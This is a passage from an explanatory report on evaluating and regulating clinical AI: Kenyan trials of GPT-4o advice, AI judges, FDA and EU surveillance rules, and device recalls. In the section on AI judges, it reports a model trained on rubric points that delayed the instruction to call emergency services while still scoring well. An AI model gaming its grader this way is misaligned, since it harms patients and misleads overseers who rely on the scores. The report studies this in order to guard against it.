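An error count is a poor measure of risk because a misspelt name and a tenfold overdose each count as one error. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) graded errors by severity in the 16 Kenyan primary care clinics mentioned earlier. Penda Health, a private social enterprise, runs the clinics, and most of the clinicians are clinical officers, not doctors. When a clinician pressed a button, a tool called AI Consult sent the patient's details, without the name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and displayed its advice on diagnosis, tests and treatment, which the clinician could ignore.

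Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 encounters from July to September 2024. They assessed the clinician's first notes, the advice, and the final notes.

| Finding | Encounters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern in the clinician's first notes | 547 | 37% |
| Severe or life-threatening concern in the first notes | 137 | 9.3% |
| False or invented content in the advice | 50 | 3.4% |
| Actively harmful advice | 115 | 7.8% |
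| Harmful advice that posed a major concern | 37 | 2.5% |

At least 65 of the 115 harmful responses contained no false statements, so counting false statements would have missed most of them. The most common problems in harmful responses were unsuitable medication (54 cases) and the omission of a critical possible diagnosis (37 cases). Some false statements were easy to spot. For example, the model expanded "FGC", which the clinician had used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

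The grades depend partly on the reviewer. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. When the team re-examined the major cases, many were matters of judgement. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down, rather than new harmful suggestions.

The harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 cases, with clinicians adopting it fully in 25 and partly in 42. The tool also removed a risk in the clinician's first notes in 118 encounters, fully in 67 and partly in 51. In another 420 encounters, clinicians kept to a potentially harmful plan, even though the tool's advice was helpful in 362 of them. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice.

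That contrast may exaggerate how readily clinicians accept bad advice. A clinician who has already prescribed the wrong drug can "adopt" advice that endorses it by leaving the prescription unchanged, but has to change the plan to accept a correction. Automation bias could still explain part of the gap.

### Why a later trial found no harm

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the tool's next version at the same clinics. This version checked the notes without being asked, was instructed to follow Kenyan treatment guidelines, and marked its concerns green, yellow or red. From April to July 2025, the team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms,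 unplanned transfers to higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so chance could explain the difference. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, which included six deaths, to the tool.

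These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because the doctors in the first study judged the harm the advice could cause. When the team followed up those cases, it also found no resulting injuries. The tool had changed between the studies too, but doctors who reviewed 1,000 red-warning responses from the later version still rated 42 as unsafe or somewhat unsafe.

Real harm could also have gone unnoticed. If harmful advice reached the notes in 4.6% of encounters, as in the first study, it would have reached the notes of about 214 of the trial's 4,693 patients. If one in 20 of them had a treatment failure as a result, the tool would have caused about 11 failures. It could have prevented just as many by correcting clinicians' errors. Even if it prevented none, 11 extra failures would be hard to distinguish from chance in a group that would have had about 94 anyway.

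The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Under the same assumptions, the rate would have had to rise to about 3%, or roughly 50 extra failures, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Serious injuries are rarer still. Even if the tool caused none among 4,693 patients, the true rate of injuries it causes could be as high as about six per 10,000. The 16 clinics had 78,366 consultations in three months of 2024, so that rate would mean up to 50 serious injuries a quarter. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which detecting modest differences in such rare events took more than 100,000 patients.

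Two weeks is also too short to see the effects of a missed cancer or untreated high blood pressure. And because Penda Health regularly audits its care, the result may not hold where nobody checks the clinicians' work. The trial is still unusually strong evidence. Sebin and Sebin cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, of which only 19 were randomised trials with real patient data.

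### Using one model to grade another

The reviewers in the first Kenyan study read 1,469 records, but clinicians used AI Consult in 36,670 consultations over the same three months. To check more output, developers use an AI judge, a language model that grades another system's text against written criteria.

The developer must first check whether the judge agrees with clinicians. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that several clinicians grade the same texts by the same criteria, without seeing one another's grades or the judge's. How often the clinicians disagree with one another shows how often to expect a good judge to disagree with them.

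Like accuracy, overall agreement can be high even when the judge is useless. If 4% of the ward's summaries leave out an important allergy, a judge that passes every summary still agrees with clinicians 96% of the time. The developer therefore needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each kind of error.

Some real judges are nearly this bad. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a decision tool for children's care in which judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe. In another study, eight judge designs detected added or altered facts well but could barely tell a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. They improved somewhat when they checked the facts in the transcript against the note one at a time. In an audit of three commercial note-writing tools, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that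 it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

Clinicians therefore have to keep reading a random sample of the texts the judge passes. If they read 300 of the ward's passed summaries and find no missing allergies, probably fewer than 1% of all passed summaries omit an allergy.

A judge becomes less reliable as a test once developers use its scores to improve the system. If they try 50 sets of instructions for the summaries and keep the highest-scoring one, they may have picked the one whose errors the judge is worst at noticing. In a study that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, developers trained a model to maximise points for separate items in its medical advice. The model could delay the decisive instruction, such as to call emergency services, and still score well by adding other advice. By doctors' criteria, its answers were less appropriate after the training. Abou Mrad and colleagues want independent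 assessors to compare the new version with the old one on cases not used in development, without knowing which version wrote which text.

### Has the system changed, or the judge?

Suppose the judge passes 95% of the ward's summaries in spring but only 88% in autumn. The summaries may be worse, the patients' records may be more complicated, or the judge may have become stricter.

To tell these causes apart, the hospital can keep a set of old summaries that clinicians have graded and have the judge grade them again. These summaries stay the same, so a clear shift in their grades must come from the judge. The hospital can also have the system summarise a fixed set of old records again and ask clinicians to compare the results with the earlier versions.

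| Judge's grades for the old summaries | New summaries of the old records | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different | As good as before | The judge has changed |
| The same | Worse | The system has changed |
| The same | As good as before | The current patients or their records are different |

Old cases cannot show whether the judge works for current patients, so clinicians also have to grade a random sample of new summaries. If they find more missing allergies while the judge's scores stay level, the judge is failing to detect a growing problem. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using a CUSUM chart to track how often clinicians and the judge disagree on such samples. An alarm would show that something had changed, and the old cases would help find out what. If a judge blocks unsafe text, they also warn against switching it off before a tested replacement is ready.

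### When the supplier changes the model

Many clinical tools run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model supplied by another company. The supplier can update the model without changing the model's name, and the clinic may notice only that the advice is different. Both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, but the trial used a version released in May 2025, months after the first study ended. Agweyu and colleagues therefore treat their result as describing one version at one point in time.

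A tool's maker can negotiate with the supplier to keep one version available and to announce changes, and can also test for unannounced changes. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices authorised, suggested one such test to the FDA in 2024, in which the maker runs the same set of cases every night and compares the results with earlier ones (*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026).

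Because the outputs vary, the maker first has to learn the test's normal range. Suppose the ward's system always summarises 160 of 200 test records correctly and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. Its average score is 180, and chance typically moves the score by about three points. A score of 170 or less would be unusual enough to investigate. If an update makes the system fail on 20 records it always got right before, the average drops to 160, and the test will almost certainly detect the change on the first night. But a new fault that affects one patient in 1,000 will probably not show up in 200 records.

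### The FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it might regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The agency states that its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy changes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years, and notes that the FDA has not settled which generative tools count as medical devices.

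The FDA suggests judging risk on a grid. One axis is what the software does, which ranges from giving general information, to directing someone to an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision or on its own. The other is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics lists some of the FDA's examples.

| Activity | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether chest pain needs emergency care |
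| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not lower its place on the grid. A chatbot may begin with general information and end up telling a patient what to do, so the FDA would consider whole, realistic conversations. It would count sending too many people to emergency care as a harm, as well as sending too few.

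*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, because people have fewer chances to catch an error when software acts alone. But the probability of harm also depends on how often the software is wrong, which the grid, like the IMDRF's matrix, leaves out.

Testing would resemble how doctors qualify. The maker would first run the finished product, not just the foundation model, through benchmarks of up to ten abilities, such as recognising emergencies, calculating doses, admitting uncertainty and giving consistent answers on repeated runs. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, through methods such as tests on past patients' data, silent trials, actors who play patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and prospective studies. Not every device would need a prospective study. AI judges could grade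 the results if they met the same standards of independence as human experts.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and suppliers of foundation models, objects to calling this "competency", arguing that the word implies a general, human-like ability. It wants the FDA to test how well a device performs each intended task instead. The objection has some merit, because a high score on a medical exam may mean only that the questions were in the model's training data.

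The FDA is also considering voluntary files on foundation models. A supplier could confidentially give the agency details of a model's training data and known failures in healthcare, along with commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any use, so each maker would still have to show that its own device is safe. Suppliers may see little reason to disclose so much, and the FDA asks what would make such files useful.

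### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA's most important question is whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before it goes on sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. This monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real output, and watching for drift.

Innolitics favours the exchange. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring covers real use and later versions. It adds that the cost of such studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics is a consultancy to device makers, so it has a commercial interest in this position, but the Kenyan evidence partly supports its argument. A trial with 9,691 patients could not rule out rare injuries, and only wide use would provide the 100,000 or more patients needed to study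 them.

The same evidence also shows that monitoring could miss harms. Without a comparison group, a clinic cannot tell 11 treatment failures that a tool caused from those that would have happened anyway. Judges that overlook omissions would approve some of the most dangerous advice. The first patients would also bear the risk while the evidence accumulated. The exchange is therefore easier to defend for a tool whose advice a clinician can check than for one that starts stroke treatment alone. Lenz doubts that the exchange will happen, because the FDA has allowed for similar ones before but has been reluctant to make them. Lenz also thinks that the monitoring might require new legal powers.

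The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, so that different makers place similar devices consistently. It also opposes treating tools for patients as riskier by default. The FDA is considering doing so because patients may be less able than clinicians to recognise a wrong answer.

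Groups that represent healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices because, they argue, developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is a strong argument for having developers test the model and track a supplier's updates. But a developer cannot tell from the model's output alone whether clinicians followed harmful advice. In Kenya, reviewers needed the clinics' notes to determine this.

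## Who must watch systems in use, and what have they found?

Post-market surveillance is the collection and analysis of safety and performance data on a product after it goes on sale. It needs both the developer and the hospital, because the developer can count the alerts a system produces but only the hospital can see what happened to the patients. Device law in the US and Europe still puts most of the duty on the manufacturer, who depends on hospitals to notice and report injuries.

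### What US law requires

A US manufacturer must tell the FDA when its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would probably do so if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five working days if the fault needs urgent action to protect the public, as Babic, Cohen and colleagues explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025). Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions.

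If the ward alert's scores froze overnight, the manufacturer would have to report the fault even if every patient recovered, because someone could die if it happened again. It is harder to judge whether a single missed patient must be reported, because the alert, as sold, misses one deteriorating patient in five even when working normally.

The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). It receives more than two million a year for devices of all kinds, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*. Over 95% come from manufacturers. RAPS describes a BMJ study in which nearly 30% were late or lacked the dates needed to tell whether they were. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for all the products it regulates, which was due to replace MAUDE that May and to show new reports in real time instead of every three months. Manufacturers'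 reporting duties stay the same, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026).

All these duties begin when someone notices an event. They don't require the maker of a typical device to check each month whether it still catches 80% of cases. A maker with an authorised change control plan has agreed to test its updates, which is different from monitoring the version already in use.

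The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance would go further. It covers the whole life of an AI device, including monitoring after deployment, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year. In October 2026 the agency still planned to finish it over the coming year, as Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). Even the final version will only make recommendations, because FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers.

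### Europe's two sets of rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must plan how to collect data on a device in use and must report serious incidents to the national authorities. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. On the ward, a rise in late responses might qualify even if no single late response did, provided someone was counting them. When a manufacturer corrects a device, it warns customers through a field safety notice.

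The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most clinical AI. The provider, usually the developer, must keep its risk management up to date throughout the system's life and collect performance data under a monitoring plan. Hospitals have separate duties, which Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act*, a paper for hospital managers. Hospitals must follow the instructions for use, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and report serious incidents. They must also make sure that the input data they control suit the system's purpose. If night staff on the ward stopped recording breathing rates, the hospital would have to deal with it, whatever the provider's monitoring showed. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

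Most of these duties are not yet in force. Dennstädt and colleagues give August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed it. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The ward alert is a medical device, so the later date applies, and until then its manufacturer mainly has to follow the medical device rules. Hospitals could use the extra time, since only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act in an EU-commissioned study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite.

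Since June 2025, Great Britain's device rules have required manufacturers to run a surveillance plan and report serious incidents, much as the EU's rules do.

### What is in the US database

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app accounted for 594 of the reports. Their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, so these are not necessarily the two most dangerous products.

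Many of the reports contain little information about AI. Manufacturers classified 91% of all the reports as malfunctions and two as deaths. Both people who died had used the glucose monitor, but nothing in either report suggested that the device contributed. In another report, an analysis of a patient's heart missed a problem, and the patient later had serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The manufacturer reported an injury, then traced the error to an analyst rather than the software. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label for this event. That seems too strict if the analyst's work was part of the service, because the hospital relied on the result as a whole.

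The 943 reports often lack key details, and more often than reports on other devices do. None included the event's location, and 73% did not indicate whether a health professional had reported the problem, compared with 43% for devices in general. Without locations, investigators cannot tell whether events cluster in one hospital, which is often the first clue that a model does not suit the patients there.

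### Why drift and bias go unreported

If the ward alert's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, it misses 150 patients in every 10,000 admissions instead of the usual 100. The extra 50 look exactly like the others, so a nurse who finds one has no reason to think the software has changed. A manufacturer who hears of the case can truthfully answer that no alert catches every patient.

Babic and colleagues make the same point about probabilities. If a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working properly. If it gives 100 patients that estimate and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated, but only someone who can see all 100 results will know. Similarly, a report about one missed patient in the ward's small group would not reveal bias, because it would not show that the alert works badly for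 the whole group.

A useless system may go unreported, because doctors who find that a tool doesn't help will probably ignore it, and nobody has a duty to report that.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if the training data or conditions of use have changed, along with checks on how the model performs in different groups. This would provide information that MAUDE lacks. But a manufacturer can only report changes it knows about, and many of those changes begin in a hospital's own routines.

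### Why the reports give no rate of harm

The FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* page warns that these reports alone can't show how often a device causes problems or how it compares with another.

| | Alert A | Alert B |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in the database | 20 | 5 |
| Admissions in which hospitals used the alert | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Reported injuries per 100,000 admissions | 1 | 5 |
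| Share of injuries that anyone reports | 10% | 50% |
| Actual injuries per 100,000 admissions | 10 | 10 |

A and B are equally safe, but B's hospitals are better at reporting. A looks four times as dangerous as B from the number of reports alone, while dividing by use makes B look five times as dangerous as A. The database contains only the report counts in the first row, and even these are uncertain evidence of harm because a report does not prove that the device caused the injury.

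### What recalls show

Manufacturers recall a device when they conclude that it is defective or could harm someone. They may take it back or correct it in place, for example with a software update. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days.

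Recalls were more common among devices that had come to market with less evidence. Manufacturers recalled 17 of the 218 devices without a clinical performance study (7.8%) and 13 of the 505 with one (2.6%). They also recalled 13 of the 180 devices for which this information was missing (7.2%).

This threefold difference shrank once the team adjusted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, the model estimated a 4.9% risk of recall in the first year without a study and 3.7% with one. The 95% credible intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true values, largely overlap, at 1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%. Missing information raised the estimated recall rate by 39%, but the interval ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. Ren and colleagues count this as evidence of a higher risk because they required an 80% probability, a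 lenient standard.

The adjusted figure could also be too low, because the team adjusted for problems that users or manufacturers had reported after the devices went on sale. If poor testing leads to such problems, and these lead to recalls, adjusting for them removes part of the effect of poor testing.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) had found a clearer link. Nearly all the devices in both studies reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require a prospective test on patients.

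| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices with at least one recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of 182 recalls came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days |
| Adjusted link with a lack of evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Rate of recall 1.39 times as high if information was missing (95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

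The share of recalls in the first year was about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. This fits the idea that faults are found soon after hospitals start using a product on their own patients.

But Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device included hardware. In the later study, manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with a machine and 2.1% of those that were software alone. A machine can need a recall because of a faulty battery or cable, however well its algorithm was tested. If machines also came with fewer clinical studies, hardware could explain part of the link that Lee and colleagues found. Together, the two studies make it plausible that untested devices fail more often, but they don't show by how much.

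Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suspect investors push such companies to launch too early. Another explanation is that these companies sell more units, so more people could find a fault.

Corrections can be slow. When Lee and colleagues finished their search in November 2024, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

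Recalls often came without public warning. Ren and colleagues found no matching MAUDE report for 29 of the 43 recalled devices, and neither a MAUDE report nor a European safety notice for 22. Some reports may exist under a different product name. Still, a hospital that watched only the public databases would probably have learned of most of these faults from the recall.

Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported problem in how people used them. A safety notice and a recall can concern the same fault, so this does not prove that misuse predicts recalls. The recall figure does match what happened in the Thai eye clinics, where an accurate model had problems with lighting and slow connections.

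### What hospitals do

Hospitals could find many of these problems first, but a large minority don't check for them. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* that most US hospitals use predictive models, about two-thirds assess them for accuracy and only half assess them for bias. These figures include hospitals that make any assessment at all, so one that tested its ward alert once, before launch, would count the same as one that plots a control chart every month.

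Hussein and colleagues reviewed 29 governance frameworks, which are sets of recommendations for how an organisation should choose, test, introduce and monitor AI. Common recommendations include a committee of clinicians, data scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patients, a silent trial before launch, a way for staff to report errors, and a plan for stopping a system that fails. The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, helped write one of the frameworks. Only six covered how to evaluate outside products, although a hospital without its own developers has to buy all the AI it uses.

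Most of the frameworks assume a large academic hospital. Duke University Health System had put 52 models through its own process by the time it published the details. A small hospital that buys two or three models may have nobody who can calculate a calibration slope. Hussein and colleagues cite interviews showing that even among academic centres, some had well-defined procedures while others relied on personal contacts, depending on their resources.

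Hussein and colleagues propose a scale with five levels, from ad hoc to leading, so that a hospital can choose a target that fits its resources. The idea is sensible, but they based the levels on published recommendations. The levels describe a hospital's procedures, and nobody knows yet whether patients are safer at level 4 than at level 2.

Hospitals may also soon lose some of the information they need. Babic and colleagues describe a US rule that requires certified health record software to include a kind of nutrition label for its predictive tools. According to ECRI's *AI Resources* page, a later proposal, HTI-5, would remove more than half of the certification criteria, including requirements on clinical decision support.

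### ECRI's reporting network and FDA contract

ECRI, a US non-profit that investigates the safety of medical technology, has run a free and confidential network since 1972 for hospitals and clinicians to report problems with devices. The network now also accepts reports of AI errors. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators of any wider danger. It also accepts reports of near misses and of faults in tools that are not legally medical devices, such as software that writes visit notes, and many of these would not appear in MAUDE.

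ECRI surveyed 124 people, most of them in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small and specialised to represent US hospitals. But if a third of the people responsible for safety can't tell whether they have seen an AI error, a voluntary reporting network will receive only a fraction of the errors that occur.

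A reporting network also shares MAUDE's main weakness, since somebody has to notice each problem. The FDA has been working towards surveillance that actively looks for problems instead of waiting for reports. By 2024 it had laid the foundations for such a system for medical devices in general and planned to begin with two devices, according to *FDA Postmarket Surveillance of Medical Devices* by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. In autumn 2025 the FDA asked for ideas on detecting changes in the performance of AI devices (Law, 2025, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*).

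On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a group of US hospitals will supply 12 months of data and ECRI will publish the results in evaluation reports and on public dashboards. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so results are unlikely before 2028. A year of data should reveal sudden faults but may be too short to show slow drift. Hospitals that volunteer probably already monitor their models well, so the results could overstate how well the devices perform nationally.

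### Central surveillance or local monitoring

Suppose 20 hospitals of the ward's size use the same alert and together have 1,000 deteriorating patients a month. If a bad software update lowered sensitivity from 80% to 70% at all of them, a central team with everyone's data would have enough cases to detect the drop in three or four days, while the ward alone would need two months or more. For a patient group with a tenth of the cases, pooling the data would cut the detection time from almost two years to about a month.

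If the alert declines in only one of the 20 hospitals, the pooled sensitivity falls from 80% to 79.5%. Detecting such a small change would take about 40,000 deteriorating patients, or more than three years. The affected hospital would find the decline far sooner in its own data. A central team can analyse each hospital separately, but it then has no more cases per hospital than the hospital itself, and 20 chances of a false alarm. It could still learn whether the hospitals where the alert has declined have anything in common, which no single hospital can do.

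Central surveillance also needs data from hospitals. FDA researchers are studying federated evaluation, in which each hospital tests the model on its own patients and shares the results but not the records. This protects privacy, but it only works if every hospital defines deterioration in the same way and can run the test, so the shortage of local staff remains a problem.

Only the hospital can act at once, and ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, wants hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes three decisions: overriding a single output, suspending the tool on a whole unit, and judging when it is safe to switch the tool back on. Even if a national dashboard showed the ward alert failing, nobody on the ward would be protected until someone there suspended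 the alert. Schabacker also doubts that a clinician's quick glance at an image is much of a safeguard unless the hospital checks how many errors such glances catch.

The stronger case is for dividing the work. Central surveillance suits shared faults, rare injuries and small patient groups, while local monitoring suits problems with data entry, staffing and how nurses respond. One reason for regulators to fund central surveillance first is that small hospitals would probably gain most from it, because they have too few patients to detect much on their own, however good their staff.

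Regulators and health services can also limit how widely a product spreads before there is evidence of how well it works. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. Yesil reports that draft guidance would restrict the use of five AI tools for prostate cancer imaging in Britain's National Health Service to a two-year trial period.

Evidence that monitoring and recalls prevent injuries is almost entirely indirect. Monitoring has found faults, and manufacturers have recalled devices that could have hurt people. But the recall studies did not count the injuries that recalls prevented, and no published study seems to compare patients in hospitals that monitor their models with patients in hospitals that don't. This weakens the case for accepting less certainty before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward, as the FDA is considering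 for generative AI.

The 20 hospitals could make such a comparison by introducing intensive monitoring in random order, as in a stepped-wedge trial. Together they have 20,000 admissions a month. If monitoring halved the ten deaths and lasting injuries that missed alerts cause in every 10,000 admissions, about five months of data would be enough to detect the change. A reduction of a quarter is more plausible, because most alerts are not failing at any given time. Detecting that would take nearly two years, plus extra time because the trial would randomise whole hospitals.
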